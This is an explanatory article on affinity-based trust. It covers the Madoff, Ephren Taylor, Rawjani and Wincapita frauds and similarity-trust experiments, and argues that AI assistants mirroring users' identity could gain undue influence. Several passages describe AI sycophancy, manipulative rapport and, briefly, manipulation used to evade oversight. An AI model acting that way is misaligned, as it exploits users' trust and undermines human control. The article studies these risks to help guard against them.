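# Affinity-based trust and undue influence by AI systems

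## What affinity fraud is and why shared identity produces trust

Affinity fraud is fraud, usually an investment scheme, that reaches victims through a group they belong to. In a Los Angeles case, a promoter from the city's Persian-Jewish community offered other members what he said were shares in well-known companies about to go public, and promised exorbitant returns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's investment markets, alleged that he was running a $7.5 million Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays the supposed profits of earlier ones. Eleven people invested, and the promoter spent nearly $1.6 million of their money on jewelry, high-end cars and VIP tickets to sporting events.

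The SEC's *Investor Alert* on affinity fraud describes this case alongside others aimed at immigrants, churchgoers and the elderly. The promoter typically belongs to the group or pretends to. He often wins over a respected community or religious leader, who passes the offer on in good faith and may lose money too. When the scheme fails, victims tend to work things out among themselves, particularly if such a leader vouched for it, so the authorities may never find out.

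An AI assistant can adopt a user's vocabulary, opinions and cultural references within a few messages, which may lead the user to trust it as they would a fellow member of their group. That trust could give the assistant more influence than its competence and honesty warrant.

### Similarity, liking and trust

Sociologists call the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed studies going back to the 1920s and found the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and advice. Race and ethnicity divided people most sharply. In one national US survey they cite, only 8 percent of adults who named at least two confidants included someone of another race, less than a seventh of the share that random choice would produce. Such figures partly reflect opportunity, since people befriend whoever is around.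 Whatever the cause, most people get much of their information from others who resemble them.

Homophily describes who associates with whom. The similarity-attraction effect is the tendency of people to like others more when they see them as similar. Because the effect depends on perception, a false impression of similarity can work as well as a true one. McPherson and colleagues also repeat an old distinction between similarity of status, such as ethnicity, age or occupation, and similarity of values and beliefs. An AI system can easily express a user's beliefs, though it has no ethnicity or age to share.

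People can like a speaker without believing them. Source credibility is how believable a speaker seems, and researchers usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. Group membership mainly affects perceived trustworthiness. People are more inclined to trust members of their in-group, a group they feel they belong to, even if the group is new or unimportant. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews experiments in which people favored their own group after researchers had assigned them to artificial groups.

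Affinity-based trust is trust given to a source because it seems to share one's group, background or views. It often involves trust transfer, which means relying on a source in one matter because of similarity it showed in another, as when someone buys shares because the seller has a similar background.

Trust is also different from persuasion. Someone can rate a speaker as warm, honest and convincing without changing their opinion. Measured persuasion is the change in a person's opinion or behavior, which a questionnaire about how persuasive the speaker seemed does not capture. The difference matters because, in experiments, similarity has often raised ratings of speakers while adding little to measured persuasion.

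### When trusting one's own group is reasonable

The in-group trust that fraudsters exploit can have a sound basis. Everett and colleagues separate two reasons for favoring one's own group. People may care more about fellow members' welfare, which is a preference, or they may expect fellow members to treat them well in return, which is a belief. That belief can be correct. Members usually deal with each other repeatedly, hear about each other's conduct and have a reputation to protect, so a cheat stands to lose more inside the group than outside it.

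A field study in Uganda supports the second reason. For *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007), Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues recruited 300 people from a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala to play a series of games, sometimes with partners of their own ethnic group and sometimes not. Each game isolated one possible explanation for cooperation. The researchers found no evidence that players were more altruistic toward their own group. However, people of the same ethnicity cooperated in settings where others did not, and they were more closely connected through social networks, which plausibly made it easier to find and punish cheaters. This suggests that people rely more on the group's ability to punish cheating than on the goodwill of fellow members.

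Greif (1993) described a larger-scale version of the same idea in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*. He argued that the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Mediterranean, could safely hire agents overseas because the merchants told one another about misconduct, so an agent who cheated one of them lost the business of all. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) calls this account "untenable", on the grounds that the traders used formal legal mechanisms and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows the coalition at work. Greif has since defended his reading in *The Maghribi traders*. The logic of his model doesn't depend on the history, but the disputed case of the traders is weak evidence that real groups police themselves so well.

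None of this protection carries over to an AI assistant. A congregation can ask a member's relatives about him and shun him if he cheats, but it has no comparable way to check or punish software. Although the company behind the assistant has a reputation to lose, that reputation is with the general public, and the assistant's fluency in one congregation's way of speaking doesn't give the company more to lose.

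Another reason to trust people who show the marks of a group is that some marks are hard to fake. Learning to speak a language like a native takes years, and so does building a record of regular attendance. Leeson (2005), in *Endogenizing fractionalization*, argues that strangers from different communities in precolonial Africa used signals that reduced the social distance between them in order to trade, and that cooperation across communities suffered when colonial institutions made those signals noisy. A sign of membership is useful for judging whom to trust only while trustworthy people show it more often than untrustworthy ones.

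Suppose that 80 of every 100 financial advisers are honest, so a client who knows nothing else about an adviser should put the probability of honesty at 0.80. Suppose too that half of the honest advisers and a tenth of the dishonest ones show signs of belonging to the client's group. Then 40 honest advisers and 2 dishonest ones show these signs. An adviser who shows them is therefore honest with probability 40/42, or about 0.95, so affinity-based trust is sound reasoning in this case.

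If the dishonest advisers learn to copy the signs, so that nine in ten of them show them, the group with the signs contains 40 honest advisers and 18 dishonest ones. The probability that an adviser in this group is honest falls to 40/58, or about 0.69. The signs are now a warning, because an adviser who shows none of them is more likely to be honest, at about 0.95, with only 2 dishonest advisers in that group.

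The last case replaces the advisers with systems that, whatever their motives, show the signs to every user. All 80 honest systems and all 20 dishonest ones show them, so the probability stays at 0.80 and the user learns nothing about honesty from the resemblance.

### How an assistant comes to resemble its user

The last of those cases most closely resembles how AI assistants work. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces each reply from the text it is given. That text includes more than the user's latest question, and any of it can shape the reply. Adapting replies to a particular user in this way is called personalization.

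*"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes several ways to personalize an AI system. The simplest is for the user, or the company deploying the system, to write instructions for how the assistant should behave and what it should know. The next is conversation history, which the model rereads as it writes. With long-term memory, the system stores facts or summaries from past conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant, and places them alongside the new question. Developers can also change the model itself through further training, known as fine-tuning.

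An assistant can act on facts about users that they never stated. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes systems that extract details from what users say and build profiles of their predicted preferences (Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*). Dialect, slang, spelling and turns of phrase are also clues to where a person comes from and whom they talk to, and a model can write the same way without being told to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that a long enough interaction history makes it possible to tailor nudges to a user's linguistic patterns.

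FPF distinguishes personalization from personality, the human-like character a system presents. A designer can give an assistant a persona with a name, a backstory and even an ethnic or cultural affinity, and present the same persona to everybody. An assistant can therefore resemble a user because of its persona, its adaptation to the user, or both. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, adds to the resemblance because a sycophantic assistant will seem to share the views of almost anyone.

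A human adviser needs considerable effort to belong to a second community and cannot belong to fifty. An AI assistant can sound at home among evangelical ranchers and secular graduate students in the same minute, with practically no extra effort, whether its advice is good or bad. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about warmth and apparent empathy, which a system can generate whether or not it has demonstrated competence.

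Personalization can still be useful to the user. A tutor that remembers which concepts a student has mastered gives better lessons, and FPF holds that providers are building these features mainly because users want them. A user may have good reason to trust such an assistant more as a tutor, but its resemblance to the user is not evidence that it is honest. If dishonest operators put more effort than honest ones into making their assistants resemble users, the user is in the same position as in the case of the copying advisers, where the figure was 0.69.

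### Undue influence

Undue influence is influence greater than the source's competence and honesty warrant. In the invented example, a client who learned to trust the signs when they were hard to fake will continue to believe that an adviser who shows them is 95 percent likely to be honest. Once the copying starts, the correct figure is 69 percent, so 26 points of the client's trust are unearned. Nobody knows the correct figure for real systems, so researchers have to look for undue influence indirectly, for instance by checking whether people follow a source's bad advice as readily as its good advice.

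An adviser can exert undue influence without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to mention to steer a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves the person with beliefs they authentically endorse. Manipulative rapport is a form of manipulation that uses friendliness or shared identity to get a person to accept something they would reject if they judged it on its merits.

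In law, undue influence is also a ground for setting aside a transaction. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals that each arose after a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his company. Lord Nicholls separated overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, from the abuse of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another. Abuse of a relationship can occur without any threat or even argument. The claimant normally has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as a gift of almost everything she owns would but a birthday present would not. The other party must then supply one. For certain relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court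 presumes the influence. Lord Nicholls's examples do not include common membership of a group, though he held that no list of relationships could be complete. Outside advice to the claimant counts in the defendant's favor but does not settle the matter, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence.

American law is similar. In *Russo v. Miller*, as summarized by LexPlug, a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold her land at a grossly inadequate price, without independent advice, after people secretly acting for the buyers talked her into it. The court held that she could undo the sale. An AI assistant that recommends a product for an undisclosed sponsor would raise a comparable question, but it is unclear whether the doctrine applies to AI. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents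 and companions* that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative uses of AI, but it does not apply in the United Kingdom. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* asks whether contracts that people sign there under such manipulation would be valid.

### Who might gain

In an affinity fraud, the promoter gains. With an AI system, there are three possible beneficiaries, and the evidence about them varies widely in quality.

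A criminal can use AI to write messages or hold conversations in the voice of a group he doesn't belong to. This use of AI is the closest to ordinary affinity fraud, because a person intends the deception and the software mainly makes the disguise easier.

A company with something to sell is a harder case because its interests and the user's overlap much of the time. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, observes that the developer controls an assistant's persona, memory and engagement settings, while the user cannot check whose interests those settings serve. Bogen expects commercial pressure to push companies toward using what they know about users to promote sponsored products or favored political views, or to hold attention. Manipulation can also arise without anyone at the company deciding on it. A company that trains its assistant on user satisfaction may end up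 with one that flatters, and *Beyond Accuracy* argues that manipulation can emerge in this way from design choices and training without any intent in the model. Lange would hold developers to the trustee's duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor. He argues that building an assistant to seem attentive and concerned amounts to an undertaking to act for the user, whatever the contract says. Legal scholars have disputed earlier proposals to treat digital services as fiduciaries, so Lange's argument concerns what developers should owe, not what they owe now.

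The remaining candidate is an AI system pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Bogen notes that safety researchers have warned of manipulation by advanced systems with access to large amounts of personal data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight if humans lost control of them. Both describe a possible future use of rapport rather than a recorded one.

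The three can also overlap. For example, a criminal may plant a message that a company's assistant repeats to a user who has come to trust the assistant. The assistant would then have the same role as the respected leader in the SEC's account, passing on an offer whose purpose it did not help choose.

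## Documented affinity frauds, from Madoff to church congregations

Bernard Madoff took money from a community he belonged to, and the SEC alleges that Arsalan Rawjani did the same. Ephren Taylor found many of his victims at churches he visited, where he needed the leaders' permission to speak. Madoff and Taylor admitted their frauds and received long prison sentences. The account of Rawjani's case below comes from a complaint the SEC filed in September 2025, before any court had tested the allegations.

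### Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran an investment firm in New York and had once chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange. He was Jewish, and he sought out older, wealthier Jewish investors. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) quotes a New York Times report that many investors came to him because of his work in the community and because he "radiated the comfortable sense of being one of them". From the 1990s onward, he put their money into a bank account instead of investing it, and paid withdrawals from the same account.

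Madoff's institutional clients made him look safe. They included Yeshiva University, the Jewish women's organization Hadassah and the Elie Wiesel Foundation for Humanity, and anyone who knew this could reasonably assume that their trustees had looked into his firm. Other investors reached him through feeder funds, which collect money from their own clients and pass it on to another manager. The largest, Fairfield Greenwich, reportedly had more than $7.5 billion with Madoff, and its clients relied on it to examine his business.

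One warning sign was that Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself. Advisers need this kind of custody to steal from clients, and only about 35 percent of the advisers in Gurun and colleagues' data had it. Relying on the SEC, which supervised the firm, protected investors no better than relying on their friends. The agency missed the fraud even though Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, gave it evidence three times, beginning in 2000.

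The scheme collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis, when many clients asked for their money back and too little new money came in. Madoff confessed to his family, his sons turned him in, and the authorities arrested him on December 11. A judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) reports that the judge was partly moved by a letter about an 86-year-old widow. Madoff had put his arm around her and told her that her money was safe with him.

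The size of the loss depends on whether it includes the profits Madoff invented. The first criminal complaint put the fraud at $50 billion, later estimates ran from $10 billion to $17 billion, and the court ordered $17 billion in restitution. About half of his clients lost nothing, because they had withdrawn at least as much as they put in. Several Jewish charities had to cut back their work, and the Chais Family Foundation, which funded educational projects in Israel, closed.

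### Ephren Taylor

Taylor was in his twenties when he became chief executive of City Capital, a small company. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2012), he advertised himself as the youngest black chief executive of a public company and as a minister's son who understood the importance of giving back. He spoke to church congregations in several cities on his "Building Wealth Tour", and people sometimes called him "Minister Taylor".

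One stop was New Birth Missionary Baptist Church, near Atlanta, where the pastor, Bishop Eddie Long, introduced Taylor on a Sunday morning. "Everything he says is based on the word of God," Long told the congregation, as Ebony reported. Long was inviting his listeners to extend the trust he had earned as their minister to a financial adviser. Some members later sued Taylor, the church and Long, as Poole (2012) reported in *SEC complaint alleges that Ponzi scheme targeted church members*. The SEC brought its own case against Taylor, City Capital and the company's chief operating officer, Wendy Connor, but not against Long.

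Taylor sold promissory notes, which are written promises to repay a loan, paying 12 to 20 percent interest, supposedly to fund small businesses such as laundries and juice bars. He also sold shares of the income from "sweepstakes machines", computers loaded with casino-like games. He told audiences that ordinary investments such as mutual funds were "foolish", and encouraged them to move their retirement savings into self-directed accounts, in which the saver chooses the investments. This gave him access to the largest sum most of them had, and meant they gave up conventional investments on the advice of the man selling the replacement.

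Taylor's evidence would not have held up if investors had checked it. His brochure for the machines included a receipt that appeared to show one machine earning $2,149.30, after expenses, in ten days. The SEC alleges the figure was the total for 26 machines before expenses, or about $83 each. When the machines lost money, Taylor and Connor allegedly told the bookkeeper to pay investors the same amount "as last month", using money from newer investors.

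City Capital pressed clients who wanted their loans repaid to renew for another year at a higher rate, and told them their money was doing good in the community. If they refused, the SEC alleges, the company ignored their calls or claimed they had already agreed to renew. New money ran short in the second half of 2010, the payments stopped after August, and Taylor resigned in October.

Much of this detail comes from the SEC's civil complaint, but the criminal case established the main facts. Taylor pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in October 2014. According to *Ephren Taylor Sentenced To Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, he defrauded more than 400 people, who had invested over $16 million and lost nearly all of it. The judge sentenced him to 19 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to repay about $15.6 million. Connor,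 who pleaded guilty to a related charge, received five years.

### Arsalan Rawjani

Rawjani lived near Dallas and was a leader of the Ismaili Muslim community there. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes a scheme that began by 2021 among his friends and acquaintances and spread through the community by word of mouth. He allegedly told investors that he would pool their money to trade options, guaranteed them a fixed monthly payment, usually 3 to 5 percent of their investment, and promised to return the whole sum after a year. At 5 percent a month, an investor would earn 60 percent in a year without any risk.

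Rawjani was himself a community leader, and he relied on referrals from existing clients rather than a famous person's endorsement. Some investors pooled their money and sent it through a single contact, so he may never have spoken to everyone whose savings he held. He broadcast his trading on YouTube and Discord and told prospective investors that they could watch him every day, but the broadcasts didn't show how much of investors' money he was trading. According to the SEC, he claimed to have raised about $18 million, but he sent only about $1 million of investors' money from his main account to a broker. Less than $166,000 in apparent profit came back.

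The paperwork should have worried investors. Most received a short contract, which Rawjani signed both for the company and as its guarantor, so his promise to pay was backed only by another promise from him. He issued no monthly statements or tax forms. He often gave clients a stack of signed, post-dated checks, some without a name or an amount, and told them to cash one each month. He had not registered the investment with the SEC. Texas had revoked his original company's registration under its tax code in June 2022, but he kept using the company's accounts.

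According to bank records, the company had $41,916 on April 14, 2022, and received $45,000 from two new investments the next day. Over the following two weeks it received nothing from trading and paid investors $55,000, which it could not have done without the new money.

The checks began to bounce in late 2023. Rawjani allegedly blamed the bank, and in May 2024 he told investors that it would soon release $1.35 million it had on hold. The bank had already closed the accounts and sent him the remaining $32,471. He had also raised more than $2 million from investors since the payments began to fail. That July, one investor demanded answers, and Rawjani showed him a laptop screen with a balance of $14 million. The investor recognized the account number as his own and called his broker, who told him the account held $400.

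The SEC says investors lost millions of dollars but gives no exact total, partly because anyone could have cashed the blank checks. It also alleges that Rawjani transferred $4.3 million to himself.

The allegations against Rawjani, if true, weaken the argument that people can trust their own group because a cheat has a reputation to lose. He had a great deal of standing to lose, but a community can punish only the cheating it knows about. A Ponzi scheme hides the cheating by paying the people who would otherwise complain, so for two years or more his clients could truthfully tell their friends that he always paid on time.

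### How honest members spread a fraud

A Finnish case provides much better data on recruitment than any of these three. Wincapita was a Ponzi scheme that one man, Hannu Kailajärvi, ran from 2003 until he fled the country in 2008. It operated as an online "investment club" and claimed to make its profits from sports betting and later from currency trading. It had more than 10,000 members, about 0.2 percent of Finland's population. People could join only by invitation from a member who knew them personally, and the rules banned public advertising.

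*How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2016) draws on data that Rantala collected by hand from more than 53,000 pages of police documents. Officers had asked members who invited them and whom they invited, so he could trace the scheme from person to person. He identified over 5,000 investors and had detailed information on more than 3,000 whom the police had questioned.

Three quarters of the investors recruited nobody. Half of the recruiters brought in no more than two people, but one brought in 120. The number of recruits roughly followed a power law, P(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−γ), where P(*k*) is the probability that someone recruited *k* people and γ is a positive constant. Rantala simulated a network with the same number of investors and the same average number of recruits per recruiter, but spread the recruits more evenly. News took an average of 161 steps from person to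 person to reach everyone in the simulated network, compared with 15 in the real one. A few well-connected members made news spread much faster, which helps explain why fraudsters court people like Long, who can reach a whole congregation at once.

Wincapita's recruiters appear to have believed in it. In a companion paper, *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (2017), Rantala found that they invested more of their own money than other members did, and that the difference equaled 13 or 14 percent of their annual income. The police concluded that only Kailajärvi knew the whole truth. Recruiters had a financial motive, since the club credited them with 200 euros for each new member and a fifth of the profits on that member's investment. But those credits had value only if the scheme was real, so they don't suggest that recruiters knew it was a fraud.

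Most members joined after the person who invited them had already made a profit. Members could withdraw money after six months, and the typical recruit joined seven months after the recruiter. A friend's story about making money from the club would therefore often have been true. Judging the friend's honesty would not have helped, because the friend was honest. The recruit needed to ask for evidence besides the payments and the balance on the website, which the friend usually didn't have.

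Asking several friends doesn't help much either. Ten members of a congregation may report that an investment pays reliably, but each of them knows only that the promoter has paid so far, which would also happen early in a Ponzi scheme.

Besides similarity, the inviter's status influenced how much people invested. Rantala compared people invited by the same member and found that they invested more when that member had a higher income or more education than they did, or was older. When the inviter had a higher income, the extra investment equaled 6 to 12 percent of the investor's annual income. People may have given more weight to advice from someone who seemed successful. But the effect was strongest when the inviter earned only slightly more than the investor, so Rantala also suggests that people feared falling behind their peers.

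About 38 percent of the investors had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 28 percent of Finnish adults, and their incomes were above average.

### Why victims hesitate to ask or report

A Ponzi scheme pays only as long as people trust it, so an investor who raises the alarm may destroy whatever chance remains of getting the money back. Promoters can exploit this. According to the SEC, Rawjani kept making occasional payments to certain investors after he could no longer pay everyone, which would have given the others a reason to wait.

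The social harm may be greater. A member who has recruited relatives has to tell them that he has lost their savings. The collapse of Wincapita in Finland ruined friendships between recruiters and their recruits, and the police files mention divorces and suicides. Several investors refused to believe the club had been a fraud, whatever evidence the police showed them. When a respected leader has vouched for the investment, reporting the fraud also means exposing the leader, which may be why victims in such cases tend to keep the matter within the group.

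People can also mistake official silence for approval. In September 2007 a Finnish television journalist suggested that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. The authorities took no visible action, and many members later told the police that the report had strengthened their faith. They assumed that someone had investigated the club and found nothing wrong. In fact the financial regulator had decided that the club fell outside its remit, and the police had little reason to investigate while nobody had lost money. More than a quarter of the investors in Rantala's data joined in the first months of 2008, after the broadcast.

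### Damage to trust after a fraud

Madoff's fraud affected many people who had never given him money. To measure this, Gurun and colleagues tested whether investment advisers in places with many victims lost more business than advisers elsewhere. They used the names and addresses of 10,276 victims in court records to find where victims were concentrated, then examined the annual filings of 3,951 advisers for two years before and two years after the fraud came to light. They excluded every firm alleged to have invested with Madoff, so that withdrawals would mostly reflect lost trust and not lost money. The researchers measured what people did with their savings, which is stronger evidence than a survey of how much they trusted advisers.

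Advisers with offices near Madoff's victims lost about 6.7 percent of the money they managed, relative to other advisers. Across the industry, clients withdrew an estimated $363 billion because of the fraud, more than twenty times the highest later estimate of the victims' losses. At least 27 percent of that money went into bank deposits. Advisers whose clients lived in regions more exposed to the fraud were over 40 percent more likely to close. The withdrawals had not reversed four years later.

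The distrust spread through the same community as the fraud. The extra withdrawals from advisers came only from clients in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. The rise in bank deposits faded within about ten miles of the victims' homes, which suggests that people were reacting more to what had happened to their neighbors than to national news.

The financial crisis is the main alternative explanation, because the fraud came to light during it and places with many Madoff victims were older and richer than average. The researchers compared advisers in areas with similar ages, wealth and religious composition and found about the same effect. They also found no difference between the two groups of advisers before December 2008. The crisis is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the areas could still have differed in some unmeasured way.

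The researchers also found that advisers who offered financial planning as well, which involves more personal contact with clients, escaped almost all of the extra withdrawals. Clients did not clearly distinguish between advisers who had custody of their money and those who did not, even though custody makes theft easy. The researchers suggest that clients may not understand this. Some of those who stayed may have had good reasons to trust their planner, but a close relationship with an adviser seems to have reassured people more than a safeguard that would have made theft harder.

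Direct victims lose more than the money they invested. In *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, Knüpfer, Rantala and Vokata compared investors in a Ponzi scheme with similar people who had not joined. The investors' earnings from work fell by 6 percent a year, which over the long run cost them twice as much as the investment. Their earnings began to fall when they joined, perhaps because they thought they were richer than they were and worked less. Earnings fell further after the scheme collapsed, which the researchers attribute to financial stress. Like the savers in the Madoff study, the victims moved away from investments that other people manage.

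### The selection problem

These cases cannot show how often trusting one's own group is a mistake. Researchers know about them because the frauds collapsed, and nobody records the far more common occasions when one church member recommends an honest accountant to another. The value of such a recommendation depends on how often honest offers arrive the same way, which cannot be estimated from frauds alone.

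Deason and colleagues studied 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The typical scheme was far smaller than Madoff's, with about 150 investors and $14.7 million. About 11 percent involved family or friends of the promoter, 10 percent a shared religion and 7 percent a shared ethnicity, while 17 percent involved elderly victims. The SEC's filings for more than half of the schemes mentioned neither elderly victims nor any tie between promoter and victim, so many schemes apparently didn't rely on affinity.

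Schemes with an affinity link lasted longer. The authors suggest that victims in these schemes may keep trusting the promoter for longer, which fits the reluctance to report described above. However, the link did not significantly predict how much money a scheme raised or what share of it the promoter kept, although the abstract suggests that affinity makes schemes more successful by all three measures. The amount raised depended more on whether the promoter paid people to recruit others.

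Even the result for duration could be misleading. If a group discovers a small fraud early and settles it privately, the SEC never hears of it, so the affinity frauds that reach court will be the longer ones. Long-running frauds that have not yet collapsed are also missing, which would push the result in the opposite direction. The SEC may also mention a shared religion in one filing and omit it in another.

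Rantala's data avoid some of these problems because they cover one scheme from the inside, but they leave out people who declined an invitation. He therefore cannot calculate how often a friend's recommendation succeeded, or whether it worked better than a stranger's would have.

The promoters in these cases shared a background with their victims, but they also promised high returns, made payments and had other people vouch for them, so the cases don't show how much of the promoters' influence came from similarity. An AI assistant that resembles its user may have little besides similarity to offer, so the frauds are a poor guide to how much influence it would gain.

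### The SEC's advice to investors

The SEC's main recommendation in *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* is to judge an investment on independent information instead of the word of a friend, relative or colleague. The SEC's reason, which the Finnish evidence supports, is that the person passing on the offer may sincerely believe in it and be wrong. The SEC advises particular caution about recommendations on social media, including those in online groups based on shared interests.

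Investors should also use the SEC's website or telephone line to check whether the seller has a license. US law requires investment professionals to be licensed or registered, but a dishonest seller can lie about it. This check would not have warned investors about Madoff, because his firm was registered with the SEC.

The next step is to check the SEC's public database or ask a state regulator whether the investment itself is registered. Some lawful investments are exempt, but an unregistered one may come without basic information about its managers and finances. According to the SEC, neither Taylor nor Rawjani had registered what he was selling. The agency also tells people to read the offering documents and to reconsider if they can't understand how the investment makes money. Wincapita's members could watch "signals" from its supposed trading system, but Kailajärvi called the details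 a business secret.

The SEC suggests comparing any "no risk" investment with a federally insured savings account, because a much higher return normally comes with a risk of loss. It also warns that promises of steady double-digit returns are consistently fraudulent, since real investments rise and fall in value. Rawjani's guaranteed 3 to 5 percent a month fails both tests, as do Taylor's "risk-free" machines, and an investor could have seen this without knowing anything about either promoter.

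Finally, the SEC asks people to report suspected fraud because it has trouble detecting fraud inside a close-knit group. Settling privately may also harm other investors. The SEC alleges that when Taylor's clients persisted long enough to get any money back, it always came from new investors.

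## Experiments on similarity and trust between people

Ephren Taylor's audiences heard about his faith, his success and his high returns together, so nobody can tell which of these persuaded people to invest. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have run experiments that separate such influences by keeping the message the same and changing only the speaker. Different experiments have measured what people thought of a speaker, whom they consulted, whether they agreed to a request or whether they changed their minds, and similarity affects some of these more than others.

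### Credible sources and their fading advantage

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of a source's credibility rather than its similarity to the reader. They gave history students at Yale four articles on current controversies and varied the author or publication named at the end of each. For example, some students read an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier questionnaire, 93.7 percent of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3 percent for *Pravda*.

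The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one attended all three sessions, providing 244 readings to analyze. The researchers calculated net change, the percentage of readings that moved a student toward the article's position minus the percentage that moved one away. Net change was 23.0 percent for the trusted sources and 6.6 percent for the distrusted ones. Students answered about the same share of factual questions correctly in both cases (84.0 and 81.5 percent), so the source's name affected whether they accepted the content but not whether they learned it.

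Four weeks later the gap had closed, as net change had fallen to about 12 percent for the trusted sources and risen to 14 percent for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with its source. They then lose their reason for rejecting a distrusted source's arguments but still remember some of them. Psychologists call the delayed rise for distrusted sources the sleeper effect, and it has been hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments in the 1970s. Later researchers found it mainly under particular conditions, such as when people learned the source only after reading the message.

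The trusted and distrusted sources differed in expertise, reputation and politics, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. It also had no neutral source, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that they could not tell whether trusted names had added to an article's influence or distrusted names had reduced it. Some later experiments on similarity have the same problem.

Shared opinions affected how students rated the articles. When a trusted source argued for something students already believed, they called the author fair in 78.3 percent of cases, compared with 57.9 percent when they had disagreed or had no opinion.

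### Paint buyers, birthdays and fingerprints

In *Communicator-recipient similarity and decision change* (1965), Timothy Brock tested whether customers in a store's paint department were more easily persuaded by salesmen who seemed similar to them. After a customer had chosen a paint, a salesman recommended one at a different price, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. He told some customers that he had recently used about as much paint as they were buying, and others that he had used many times more, which should have made him seem more of an expert. Customers switched more often when the salesman's experience resembled their own, whether the paint he recommended cost more or less.

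Brock's experiment measured actual persuasion, since the customers were spending their own money, but the similarity concerned the product they were buying. Someone painting one bedroom may reasonably think that a person who has just painted one bedroom understands the job better than a contractor does. The result is therefore weak evidence for trust transfer. It also doesn't show that similarity generally beats expertise. *The Effect of Salesman Similarity and Expertise on Consumer Purchasing Behavior* (Woodside and Davenport, 1974) varied the two separately in a music store, and expertise increased sales more.

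Burger, Messian and colleagues (2004), in *What a Coincidence!*, found that undergraduates were more likely to agree to a request if they believed they had the same birthday as the person asking, although a shared birthday has nothing to do with whether a request is reasonable. A shared first name and similar fingerprints had the same effect. In the first-name experiment, the coincidence more than doubled the amount of money participants gave.

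Participants did not become more compliant when they had something in common with a person other than the requester, so the pleasure of noticing a coincidence cannot explain the effect. The effect also did not occur when participants believed that the fingerprint feature was common, which suggests that an adviser who visibly resembled everyone would gain little from the resemblance. The researchers concluded that similarity creates a brief positive feeling toward the requester, and that people often respond to requests with mental shortcuts.

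These experiments measured compliance. A student can do a small favor for someone who shares their birthday without believing anything that person says, and may be much more careful when a large sum of money is at stake.

### Trusting strangers from one's own group

Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi (2009), in *Group-Based Trust in Strangers*, measured trust by having participants choose which of two strangers would decide their share of a sum of money. Both strangers controlled the same sum and could divide it however they liked. One attended the participant's university or studied the same subject, and the other did not.

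Participants strongly preferred the stranger from their own group, even when that group had the less flattering stereotype. But the preference disappeared when participants believed the stranger did not know which group they belonged to. They seem to have expected group members to treat one another well, which a stranger can do only after recognizing a fellow member. If they had simply thought their own group contained more generous people, the stranger's ignorance should not have mattered. A promoter who tells a congregation that he shares its faith makes sure both sides know about the connection.

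Many other experiments have compared how people treat members of their own group and outsiders. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined their results in a meta-analysis. People cooperated more with their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (*d* = 0.32), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If cooperation followed a bell curve, a random person dealing with a fellow member would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if group membership made no difference.

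This is a modest effect on cooperation. Someone may cooperate with a fellow group member in a game without accepting that person's opinion about shares.

### Liking the group or expecting fair treatment

In-group trust could come from caring about fellow members or from expecting fair treatment from them, and the meta-analysis contains evidence for both. In some of the games, one player divides the money and the other has no say. The first player doesn't need to predict the other's behavior, but the in-group effect was still 0.19. It rose to 0.42 in games where each player's payment depended on what both did, and it was also stronger when both players knew they shared a group.

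Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) examined expectations directly, using invented groups. They told 287 participants in Japan that their taste in paintings placed them in the "Klee group". Each participant then chose between two options, A and B, in a game with a partner. If both chose A, each received 200 yen. A player who chose A alone received nothing, while a player who chose B always received 100 yen. Choosing A therefore has the higher expected payoff for a player who believes the partner is more than 50% likely to choose A.

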